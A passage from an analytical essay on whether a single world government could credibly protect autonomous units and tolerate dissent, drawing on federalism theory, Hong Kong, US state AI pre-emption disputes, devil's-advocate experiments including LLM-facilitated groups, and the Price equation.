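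Such a city could hardly test the basis of sovereignty, or who has the final say and by what right. A charter might let residents elect their own legislature, and the centre could see how well it worked. But residents could not learn how they would fare without the centre, because the centre would have granted the charter and could withdraw it. Honduras's court set a similar limit when it ruled that no experiment could alter some parts of the constitution. Some libertarians have tried to avoid the problem by planning "seasteads", floating settlements outside any state's territory. Attempts near French Polynesia and Thailand failed when governments opposed them, and a singleton would control all waters.

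A charter city under a singleton would also lack the guarantor that Romer proposed. A central government can protect a city from lower levels of government. The Center for Global Development's questions and answers on charter cities suggest that India's could guarantee every Indian the right to enter and leave a new city, and a singleton could enforce the same right against a hostile province. But if the singleton broke the charter, there would be no outside country, such as Canada, to run the courts. Próspera's investors could at least take Honduras to a tribunal that Honduras did not control, and advocates of charter cities rely on the right to seize a defaulting state's assets abroad. A singleton would have no assets abroad, and any tribunal would need its permission to hear the case.

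## Whether a supreme power can bind itself to respect autonomy

Under a singleton, a charter city or any other autonomous unit would have to trust the power that granted its autonomy, because a centre strong enough to protect a province from its neighbours is also strong enough to abolish it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Even if the centre sincerely promises autonomy today, the promise is credible only if the centre will still want to keep it when breaking it becomes tempting.

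### What it costs to break a promise

Suppose a centre can gain G, once, by overriding a unit, perhaps by seizing its revenue. The units then resist by withholding taxes, striking or refusing to carry out orders, which costs the centre L in every later period. The centre gives the next period a weight of d, a number between 0 and 1, and the period after that a weight of d². Its total loss is dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which adds up to dL/(1−d). It keeps its promise only if

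G ≤ dL/(1−d).

If G is 10 and d is 0.8, the right-hand side is four times L. The centre keeps its word if L is 3, because the total loss of 12 exceeds G, but breaks it if L is 2, because the loss is then only 8. When the centre gives more weight to the future, the units need less resistance to hold it to its word.

| Weight on the next period (d) | Smallest L that protects the unit when G is 10 |
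|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 |

A singleton that expected to rule for thousands of years might be very patient, which is mildly reassuring. But the protection falls towards zero as the units lose their power to resist, and if L is zero, no amount of patience helps. Patience also does little when the gain from overriding a unit is permanent. If the centre would gain g in every period, starting now, it keeps its promise only if g is at most dL. With d at 0.8 and L at 3, it would break its promise for any lasting gain above 2.4 a period.

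L also depends on how many units resist. Suppose there are ten units, and each can impose a loss of 0.3 per period on the centre. If only the victim resists, the centre's total loss is 1.2, far below the 10 it gains. If eight resist, the loss is 9.6, so at least nine must resist for the loss to exceed the gain. A centre that starts with an unpopular unit, which the others will not defend, can therefore break its promise with little loss.

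A singleton's supremacy does not make L zero, because a province that could never overthrow the singleton may still be hard to govern against its will. But most of what would make a singleton secure, such as close surveillance and a monopoly on force, would also make resistance easier to suppress.

### Why some federations last

Riker defined a federation as a state in which two levels of government rule the same land and people, each level is autonomous in at least one area, and something guarantees that autonomy. According to Volden's *Origin, Operation, and Significance* (2004), Riker held that federations begin as a bargain among politicians with military and expansionist aims. Some want more territory, usually to meet a foreign threat or prepare an attack, but cannot or will not conquer it. Others give up part of their independence in return for protection or a share of the gains. Later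 scholars have disputed Riker's claim that a military threat is necessary. If he was even partly right, a singleton would lack the usual reason to offer such a bargain, since it would have no enemies and no need for partners.

The parties to the bargain may not keep it. Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova argue in *Designing Federalism* (2004) that constitutional clauses cannot enforce themselves and are "parchment barriers" unless politicians find it in their own interest to uphold them. Americans, for example, settled the supremacy of federal over state law only by fighting a civil war.

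Markets need a state that can enforce contracts, but a state with that power can also confiscate wealth. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, thought that a certain kind of federation, which he called market-preserving, had solved this problem in England and the United States. Such a federation has five features: there are at least two levels of government, each with its own sphere; their autonomy is self-enforcing; the lower governments have the main responsibility for regulating the economy; they cannot put up trade barriers against one another; and they cannot print money or borrow without limit. A province that overtaxes its businesses then loses them to its neighbours and has to bear the loss itself.

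According to Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism*, Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman replied in 1997 that under many plausible conditions federations would not behave as Weingast predicted, and that further decentralisation might reduce efficiency. The theory requires the units' autonomy to be self-enforcing, which is doubtful under a supreme power. Weingast and two colleagues applied the theory to China, where the centre later took back much of the freedom it had allowed.

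*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo, 2005), which Weingast co-wrote, models what a federation needs to be self-enforcing. The states need a centre that can provide common goods, such as defence, and penalise states that do not contribute. The stronger they make it, the more easily it can take over their powers. They can restrain it with a trigger strategy, in which every state cooperates until the centre oversteps its limits and then all of them stop cooperating. This requires them to agree on what counts as overstepping, and a constitution can help by setting limits that everyone recognises. In the paper's example with ten units, nine might resist if the relevant clause is clear, compared with four if it is vague. How hard it is to leave also matters, because a state that can realistically leave can refuse bad terms, an option nobody would have under a singleton.

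Even where retaliation is possible, Bednar (2008) points out in *The Safeguards of Federalism* that it also hurts those who carry it out, so it does little to prevent minor violations, and that threats can escalate quickly. No province will stop paying taxes because a ministry has slightly exceeded its powers, so a centre could take over a great deal in steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

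Bednar therefore looks for protection from several sources. Structural safeguards divide power within the central government, political ones work mainly through parties, judicial ones through courts, and popular ones through voters. *The Robust Federation* (Bednar, 2009) argues that these safeguards cover different violations and fail in different circumstances, so each can make up for weaknesses in the others. If each of the four misses three violations in ten and they fail independently, fewer than one violation in a hundred gets past all of them, but three in ten do if a shared weakness makes them miss the same violations. *Polarization, diversity, and democratic robustness* (Bednar, 2021) warns that hostility between parties is a special threat to this system. Judges, legislators and voters who put one party first may all excuse the same violation. Under a singleton that appointed the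 judges, ran the only party and controlled the news, every safeguard would have the same weakness.

*Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026) lists conditions in which federalism offers little resistance: units that depend on the centre for money, courts that the centre has captured, central control of local elections, and rules that are informal or easy to amend. Federal institutions may then help an authoritarian centre by carrying out its policies. Dependence on central money is not decisive on its own, however. Filippov and his co-authors report that Belgium's regional and local governments collected only 6 per cent of government revenue in 1997, compared with 52 per cent in Canada. Belgium's regions are still well protected, because the constitution requires equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister, and neither language group can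 change the main federal rules without the other.

### What could replace the power to resist

Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn (1999), in *A Political Theory of Federalism*, argue that courts alone cannot protect provincial autonomy. A national court depends on the national government for its appointments, its budget and the enforcement of its rulings, so it tends to defer to that government while being strict with the provinces. The paper recommends first dividing power within the national government. A divided government finds it hard to encroach on the provinces' powers or to punish judges, who can then stop the provinces from breaking the rules.

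Their best evidence for divided power is Britain, which had no federal constitution. From about 1690 the Crown, the Lords and the Commons could each block legislation, and members of Parliament owed their seats to local interests. The French king's council produced more legislation in an average four months than Parliament did in George I's entire reign of nearly thirteen years. Local elites in Britain taxed and regulated largely as they liked. In the nineteenth century disciplined parties brought the Commons under the control of whoever led the majority, and local autonomy lost its protection without anyone repealing a guarantee. When the Greater London Council became a nuisance to Margaret Thatcher's government, Parliament abolished it by an ordinary act, and it closed in 1986.

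A singleton could divide its highest agency in a similar way, with separate bodies that must all agree before it overrides a unit. The division will last only if each body can defend its own share of power, so the commitment problem reappears at the top. Division can also do harm. In early modern Poland, any member of parliament could block its decisions, which helped to ruin the state. In the United States, the obstacles that protected states from Congress also protected Jim Crow.

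Sincere values could restrain the centre even if the units had no power. If V is the centre's loss from shame or broken principle when it breaks a promise, the condition becomes G ≤ V + dL/(1−d), which a large enough V satisfies even when L is zero. Governments sometimes give way without being forced. In 1981 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that Pierre Trudeau could legally ask Britain to change the Canadian constitution without the provinces' agreement, but that doing so would violate an established convention. No court could enforce the convention, but Trudeau went back to negotiate and won over nine of the ten provinces. He also had to face voters, so it is hard to say how much of his restraint was principle. The larger difficulty is that rulers die or change their minds, and their successors may not share their scruples.

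The fourth possibility is a rule that nobody may amend. West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish the country's division into states, and the rule has held for more than 75 years. But West Germany also had strong state governments, a powerful constitutional court and competing parties. East Germany's constitution of the same year provided for states too. The government replaced them with administrative districts in 1952, and in 1958 the parliamentary chamber that represented the states raised no objection to its own abolition. An unamendable clause mainly helps people who are already able to resist, by making it clear when the rule has been broken. It can also work against autonomy, as when Honduras's court used unamendable articles to end the charter cities. Some writers propose that an AI system should enforce such a rule. This would remove the dependence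 on human successors but require an enforcer that nobody could alter.

### Hong Kong

In the Joint Declaration of December 1984, Britain agreed to hand Hong Kong to China in 1997, and China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy in everything except defence and foreign affairs. Hong Kong would keep its laws, courts, currency and capitalist economy for fifty years. China's legislature wrote these promises into the Basic Law of 1990, but gave its own Standing Committee the final power to interpret them. Hong Kong's highest court later read the Basic Law as giving many mainland-born children of residents the right to live in the city. In 1999 the Standing Committee used its power for the first time and set that reading aside.

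At first Beijing had a lot to lose. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent the size of China's in 1997, and the city was China's main link to foreign capital. Chinese leaders also hoped that a successful Hong Kong would persuade Taiwan to accept similar terms. The Basic Law required Hong Kong to pass its own law against subversion and secession. When the city's government tried to do so in 2003, about half a million people marched in protest. The government dropped the bill, and Beijing did not impose one itself.

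In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to the mainland set off much larger protests, some of them violent. The government withdrew that bill as well, and in November pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. By then Hong Kong's economy was only about 2 per cent the size of China's, mostly because the mainland had grown so fast, and Shanghai and Shenzhen had large financial markets of their own. The protests also changed Beijing's calculation. G is fixed in the inequality, but a centre that sees resistance as a threat to its rule gains more by crushing it. A unit may therefore be worse off resisting than not resisting if its resistance alarms the centre but is too weak to deter it.

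On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without going through the city's legislature, and residents could not read the text until it took effect that night. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. It overrides local law, the Standing Committee interprets it, and local courts have no jurisdiction over the security office that Beijing opened in the city. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and had a committee vet every candidate. In March 2024 the new legislature unanimously passed a further security law of the kind that protest marches had stopped in 2003.

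Beijing argues that national security was never part of Hong Kong's autonomy, and that the city had failed for 23 years to pass the security law it was obliged to enact. This argument has some legal basis, but it does not explain the electoral changes of 2021, which moved away from universal suffrage, the ultimate aim named in the Basic Law.

Hong Kong's autonomy was promised in a treaty with a foreign power, which no unit under a singleton would have. Britain declared China in breach of that treaty, the Joint Declaration, but it names no court to settle the dispute, and in 2017 China's foreign ministry had already called it a historical document without practical significance. The United States ended the city's special trade status and imposed sanctions on officials. Britain opened a visa route that more than 160,000 people had used by early 2025. The visa route helped the people who left,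 but Beijing could withstand the foreign pressure, and Hong Kong still led the world's stock exchanges in new share listings in 2025.

In December 2025 Hong Kong's Democratic Party, once the city's largest opposition party, voted to dissolve itself. A day later a court convicted Jimmy Lai, founder of the newspaper Apple Daily, of colluding with foreign forces, and in February 2026 he received a 20-year sentence. Yet Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs territory, low taxes and common-law courts for business disputes, and Chinese officials suggest that the arrangement may continue after 2047. Beijing has kept the parts of its promise that still benefit it, as it did with Shenzhen's commercial freedoms.

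### American states and artificial intelligence

American states are much better protected than Hong Kong, and a dispute over their artificial intelligence (AI) laws shows several of Bednar's safeguards in operation. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws (pre-emption). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state bills on AI in 2025, of which 131 became law.

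Congress came close to halting this activity in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then tried to curb state laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already implicitly overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that neither the president nor the commission can pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

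A central government can get a state to change its law without winning in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis had already asked for changes when he signed the original act.

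By early December 2026 no federal statute had broadly overridden the states' AI laws, and neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling. The leading bill in Congress began as a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate those who deploy or use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

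The bill's prospects then changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan proposed that the act only set a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. She has not released the full text, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

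Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, says companies operating across the country need consistent rules. His example, reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, is online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He adds that small businesses find such conflicts hardest to manage and may withdraw from some states. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. However, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA assumes would come from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is weak evidence of what a patchwork of state laws costs.

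Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. The National Governors Association agreed on a similar division in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia also objects to a three-year ban on new state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

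The argument about laboratories is stronger for some AI laws than for others. A state that restricts how its own schools or employers use AI tries the rule on its own residents, and other states can watch what happens. A state that tells a developer how to test a model may in practice set the rule for everyone, since the developer sells the same model across the country. In that case, the experiment no longer meets Brandeis's condition that it pose no risk to the rest of the country. This makes uniform federal rules for developers easier to defend, though an early national rule would end the comparison of different approaches to a technology that nobody yet knows how to regulate.

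Trahan's floor would let states test stricter rules than the federal ones but not looser ones, so nobody would learn whether the federal rules were stricter than they needed to be. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. A state law might require fewer audits than the federal law but give injured people a right to sue, and it isn't obvious which of the two protects people more. If a federal agency makes that judgement, the states' autonomy will depend on how the agency interprets the promise.

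## Permitted dissent inside ruling institutions

A central government that does not reliably leave its provinces alone may still correct itself if its own officials can tell it that it is wrong. Governments have arranged this in several ways. In assigned dissent, a superior tells somebody to argue against a proposal, whatever that person believes. In protected dissent, people who really disagree may say so without punishment. In organised opposition, the objectors may take office if they win enough support. Hanson's breakaway cultures are also a form of dissent, but their members leave instead of arguing with the ruler.

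### Objecting by appointment

The best-known assigned dissenter worked for the Catholic Church. From 1587, an official called the promoter of the faith had to argue against every candidate for sainthood, looking for character flaws and natural explanations for supposed miracles. His opponent was called God's advocate, so people came to call him the devil's advocate (Varol, 2018).

In 1983 Pope John Paul II made the canonisation process less like a trial. An official called the relator now supervises a written account of the candidate's life, and the promoter of the faith chairs the theologians who discuss it. John Paul canonised 482 people, compared with 98 under the earlier popes of the century. Three groups of martyrs, from Korea, Vietnam and China, account for 340 of the 482, and the Church had also reduced the number of miracles it required, though critics blame the increase on the loss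 of the devil's advocate. The Church can still listen to real opponents, as it did before beatifying Mother Teresa, when it took evidence from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a book attacking her.

The philosopher Agnes Callard defends the role of devil's advocate in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*. Some methods of avoiding bias work by avoiding deliberation altogether. She thinks this is wrong for a judgement such as whether somebody is a saint or a criminal, because a group that venerates or punishes should act on reasons it has thought through. A devil's advocate takes part in the group's deliberation and helps protect it from bias.

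Israel has a permanent office for challenging its military intelligence analysts. In 1973 its military intelligence chiefs were convinced that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and they explained away the signs of an attack. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. After an official inquiry, military intelligence set up a small review department, whose officers study the same material as the analysts and argue for other conclusions. They report directly to the head of military intelligence, so the analysts can't suppress a paper that criticises them.

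There was some dissent before the 1973 attack, although Ward (2026), in *The 10th Man*, blames the failure on a lack of it. In the days before the attack, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the southern command, wrote two papers arguing that Egypt's military exercise was a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on. The review department did not prevent a second surprise in 2023. That July, an Israeli signals analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained. A colonel thought the scenario was unrealistic, and Hamas attacked on 7 October.

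When a reviewer is assigned to object, the objection itself is not evidence that the analysts are wrong, however able the reviewer is. Suppose that one crisis in fifty ends in war and the reviewer must object every time the analysts predict peace. The chance of war is still 2 per cent after the objection, so the reviewer can change minds only through the quality of the arguments. Suppose instead that an analyst objects only when she is worried, and that she does so before 80 per cent of wars and in 10 per cent of the crises that pass without war. Her objection alone raises the chance of war to about 14 per cent.

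### What the experiments found

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate has the same effect as a sincere dissenter. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants in groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each read arguments that seemed to come from the other three members but that the researchers had written. Two of these supposed members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high award. The argument for a high award was worded identically whether it was presented as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate role assigned by the experimenter. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly produced more reasons for what they already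 believed.

A second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the number and quality of solutions people proposed when they heard a sincere dissenter or one of three devil's advocates: one whose own opinion was unknown, one who openly disagreed with the assigned position, and one who openly agreed with it. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than all three, surprisingly even the one who believed the argument. Apparently people discount an objection when they know somebody requested it, so a government that appointed its sincere critics as official critics might weaken them. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

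*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) used more realistic participants, 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. The researchers put them into groups of three, in which either all preferred the same option or one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured each group's bias towards seeking information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

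Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Nobody could identify the best candidate alone, because each member held only part of the information. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate, while groups whose members began with different favourites chose the best candidate more often, even when every favourite was wrong.

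Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments, gives more support to assigned roles. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, a debate between plans built on opposite assumptions, more effective than unchallenged expert advice.

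Schwenk's result is compatible with Nemeth's because he compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while she focused on comparing a devil's advocate with a real dissenter. A ruler whose advisers all agree would probably gain something by telling one of them to object, and more by hiring someone who disagrees. But the critics in these experiments had little to fear from the people they criticised, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen in a ministry.

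### Artificial devil's advocates

People often argue badly for positions they do not hold. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) proposes using AI agents instead and cites an earlier test in which an AI agent improved group decisions under the right conditions.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three did a hiring task, with each member given only part of the information. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the discussion. It summarised what people had said, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It did not know which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of the groups with the model and 32.6 per cent of those without it. Arguing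 for an alternative may have contributed little to the gain, since nearly all the participants also received summaries. Because the measure requires unanimity and the model made unanimous votes of any kind more likely, some of the gain may also come from better coordination.

An AI critic can also do harm. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed AI members in some of their 572 three-member groups without telling the 905 human participants, who recognised them only 31 per cent of the time. When a group had two people and one argumentative AI, the people felt less safe speaking up (by about 0.7 of a standard deviation), and independent raters scored the discussion lower. Participants' own answers improved when they ranked equipment for survival in the cold, a task with a known solution, but not in an ethical dilemma or a creative writing task.

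Only Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, gave some participants power over others. They divided 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", gave the junior information that favoured a bolder choice, and told the seniors they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and another with it. In half the groups, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The juniors rated the experience from 1 to 7.

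| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relaying the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Relaying the juniors' objections through the AI protected their identities but made the objections easier to dismiss, because the seniors thought they came from a machine. One senior admitted to ignoring the AI. The counterarguments pleased the juniors, yet across the experiment the groups still did what the seniors wanted about 80 per cent of the time. The ratings are rough because each AI condition had only 12 juniors, but a ruler could still draw the unwelcome lesson that a machine which always objects may make subordinates more content without giving them more influence.

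Disagreement can also do harm when the original judgement is sound, and a government rarely knows in advance which of its judgements are wrong. In *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions*, 807 adults made 4,564 predictions and discussed each one with an AI. An AI that disagreed helped more than one that agreed when the first prediction was wrong, but talking to an AI made accurate predictions worse.

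### Shielding people who mean it

In 1970 dozens of American diplomats signed a letter objecting to the invasion of Cambodia, and President Nixon wanted to fire them. The next year the State Department created the Dissent Channel, which let staff send objections to senior officials in Washington and expect a reply. Its rules forbade reprisals. The channel also suited the government, because it gave diplomats a reason to complain in private.

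Its most famous early message came in April 1971 from Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca. He forwarded a protest by 20 American officials at their government's silence while Pakistan's army was killing civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Pakistan was helping President Nixon arrange secret talks with China, so he and his adviser Henry Kissinger kept their policy and removed Blood. In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats signed a message against a ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries, and the president's spokesman suggested that they could leave if they did not like it. In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, staff at the embassy there sent a message warning that the Afghan government might soon collapse. The secretary of state read it and replied.

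China's emperors had a far larger institution, the censorate. Under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), around a hundred investigating censors toured the provinces and audited offices, and they could accuse any official directly to the throne. They were also supposed to tell the emperor when he was wrong. Most were young and held low rank, so they had little to lose and could make their names by accusing powerful people.

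Custom required emperors to tolerate honest criticism, but no court could force them to. In 1519 more than a hundred officials protested against the Zhengde emperor's plan to tour the south. He had them beaten, and at least eleven died. In 1566 an official named Hai Rui, who was not then a censor, told the Jiajing emperor that he was vain and neglected his duties. Hai Rui is said to have bought his own coffin first. The emperor put him in prison, where he stayed until the emperor died.

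The censorate worked better against officials than against emperors. A ruler has a reason to protect censors who tell him which governors are stealing, because the governors are stealing from him. He has less reason to protect anyone who blames him.

### Opponents who may take over

In Britain, the largest party outside the government is the official opposition. The state pays its leader a salary, and its members shadow each minister. The party also chooses the subject of debate in the House of Commons on most of the days set aside for opposition parties. An opposition member chairs the committee that examines public spending.

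The opposition, unlike a censor, can replace the people it criticises. In May 1940, after a failed campaign in Norway, Labour forced a vote on Neville Chamberlain's conduct of the war. He won by 81 votes, far below his usual majority of more than 200, and dozens of MPs on his own side voted against him. Labour then refused to serve under him in a coalition, and he resigned two days after the vote.

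An opposition that hopes to win office has a reason to search for failures that the government is hiding, but also to attack good policies and keep quiet about popular mistakes. When the Commons voted on invading Iraq in March 2003, Conservative leaders supported the government, and 139 Labour members rebelled against their own prime minister.

A singleton could allow organised opposition, since the people who run its highest agency can be replaced, as they would be in Bostrom's democratic world republic. Those people will be tempted to describe a threat to their jobs as a threat to the agency. They might also allow an opposition that exists only in form. East Germany had four parties besides the ruling SED, with a fixed share of the seats in parliament. Until the autumn of 1989, that parliament passed every law unanimously except the legalisation of abortion in 1972, when 14 members voted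 no and eight abstained.

### How rulers ration dissent

Mao Zedong invited more criticism than most dictators, then punished people who offered it. In May 1956 he called on writers and scientists to "let a hundred flowers bloom", and in February 1957 he told a large meeting that people should be free to criticise the Party. Earlier purges had made most intellectuals wary, but in the spring of 1957, after weeks of official encouragement, many complained about ignorant officials and privileges for Party members, and some attacked the Party's monopoly of power. Students at Peking University covered the walls with posters.

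On 8 June the People's Daily began attacking the critics. The version of Mao's February speech published later that month contained six tests for telling good criticism from bad, which his original audience had not heard. The most important were support for socialism and for the Party's leadership. The Party labelled about 550,000 people "rightists", and many lost their jobs or went to labour camps.

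Mao later boasted that he had invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers campaign to lure snakes out of their holes. Some historians believe him, while others think he expected mild criticism and was surprised by how harsh it was. Either way, officials learned to keep quiet, and very few questioned the impossible harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward. In the spring of 1959 Mao urged officials to show the courage of Hai Rui, a Ming dynasty official who had criticised his emperor. That July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a private letter to Mao, who circulated it to other leaders and dismissed him. The historian Wu Han, who had responded to the same appeal with a play about Hai Rui, died in prison in 1969.

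China's later leaders have been more selective about what they censor. For a 2013 study, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after they appeared, then checked which ones the censors had deleted. About 13 per cent had been removed. Harsh criticism of officials and policies mostly survived, but the censors deleted large numbers of posts about events that might bring crowds onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government.

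Critical posts might differ from other posts in ways King, Pan and Roberts could not see, so they also ran an experiment, published in 2014. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted posts with randomly assigned content. Posts about protests and other collective action were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events. Criticising the government made no clear difference. The researchers argue that the central government can use criticism to identify unpopular local officials, whereas collective action could threaten the regime.

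Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky objected in 2019 that many of the critical posts in the first study answered official requests for comment. They found that, outside those consultations, censors did delete criticism more often. The randomised experiment is less open to this objection, but both studies date from before Xi's tighter controls took full effect. In September 2013 China's highest court ruled that a person could go to prison for a defamatory post if others shared it 500 times.

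### Whether information is enough

A sceptic would say that dissent which cannot replace the ruler can only inform him, and that this changes nothing if he already knows about the problem and benefits from it. Blood's telegram supports this view, since Nixon and Kissinger understood what was happening in Dacca but cared more about China.

Rulers are sometimes unaware of a problem, or have not yet decided what to do about it. In March 2003 police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old designer, because he was not carrying a residence permit. He died three days later after being beaten in custody. A local newspaper, the Southern Metropolis Daily, exposed the case in April, and in May three legal scholars petitioned the national legislature to review the rules under which the police had held him. By some estimates these rules had put more than a million people a year into detention.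 In June the central government abolished the rules, although it faced no election and no opposition party was in a position to replace it.

Public anger helped, so information alone did not produce this result. A clearer example of information changing policy comes from 1961, when Liu Shaoqi, then China's head of state, spent 44 days in Hunan to find out why people were starving. Villagers were afraid to answer him at first. Once they talked, he learned how much they hated the communal canteens where the Party made them eat, and within weeks the leadership let villages close them. The information came too late for most of the famine's victims, largely because the Party had spent four years frightening the people who could have supplied it sooner.

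The reform of 2003 did not protect the people who had brought it about. The next year a court jailed the newspaper's general manager for corruption, which his colleagues saw as revenge. One of the three scholars, Xu Zhiyong, later organised a civil rights movement and in 2023 was sentenced to 14 years in prison for subversion. Another, Teng Biao, moved to the United States and continued to criticise the Party from there. A critic of a singleton could not move beyond its reach in this way.

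Ending an abusive form of detention left the Party's leaders in charge and probably made them more popular. They had much less reason to welcome evidence that they themselves should be removed. Chinese officials could tell Beijing that the police were beating migrants, just as Ming censors could tell an emperor that a governor was stealing, but neither group could remove the ruler. Chamberlain had plenty of information about Norway but resigned only when he could no longer form a government.

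## The argument that designed diversity lacks the stakes of rivalry

A ruler who tolerates critics, licenses a charter city or orders a pilot scheme can still ignore what they reveal. This is the root of the most serious objection to designed diversity. Rivalry between states corrects errors, on this view, because it is dangerous to the people in charge, and nobody can arrange a safe copy of it. The argument runs as follows:

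1. When independent states compete, a ruler who fails pays for it by losing revenue, territory or office.
2. The ruler does not control the judges, since foreign armies, lenders and emigrants reach their own verdicts.
3. Nobody chooses the test, so it may expose a weakness that no ruler thought to look for.
4. A centre that sponsors diversity picks the variants, decides what counts as success, and can rescue or cancel any unit.
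5. Mistakes that the sponsor shares with its units therefore go untested.

Suppose a world government in 1800 had sponsored fifty constitutions with different parliaments, courts and taxes. Its officials would almost certainly have limited the vote to men in all fifty. They would have learned nothing about whether excluding women was a mistake, however honestly they compared the results.

### What selection adds to variety

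In 1970 George Price, an American geneticist working in London, published an equation that separates the effect of selection on an average from everything else that changes it. The selection part is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is a unit's trait, w is its fitness (the factor by which it grows or shrinks), and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance is positive if units with more of the trait also tend to have higher fitness.

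Suppose three units of equal size have courts that score 1, 2 and 3 for honesty. The first unit shrinks by half, the second stays the same and the third grows by half, so their fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The average score is 2 and the average fitness is 1. Multiplying each unit's difference from the average score by its difference from the average fitness gives 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The mean of these products, one third, is the covariance. Dividing it by the average fitness of 1 leaves it unchanged, so average honesty rises from 2 to 2⅓. If all three units had the same fitness, the average would not change, even if their scores were 1, 50 and 99.

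A centre can change the result by changing what happens to the units.

| What the centre does | Fitness of the units scoring 1, 2 and 3 | Change in average honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the results stand | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | +0.33 |
| Taxes the best unit to support the worst | 0.75, 1, 1.25 | +0.17 |
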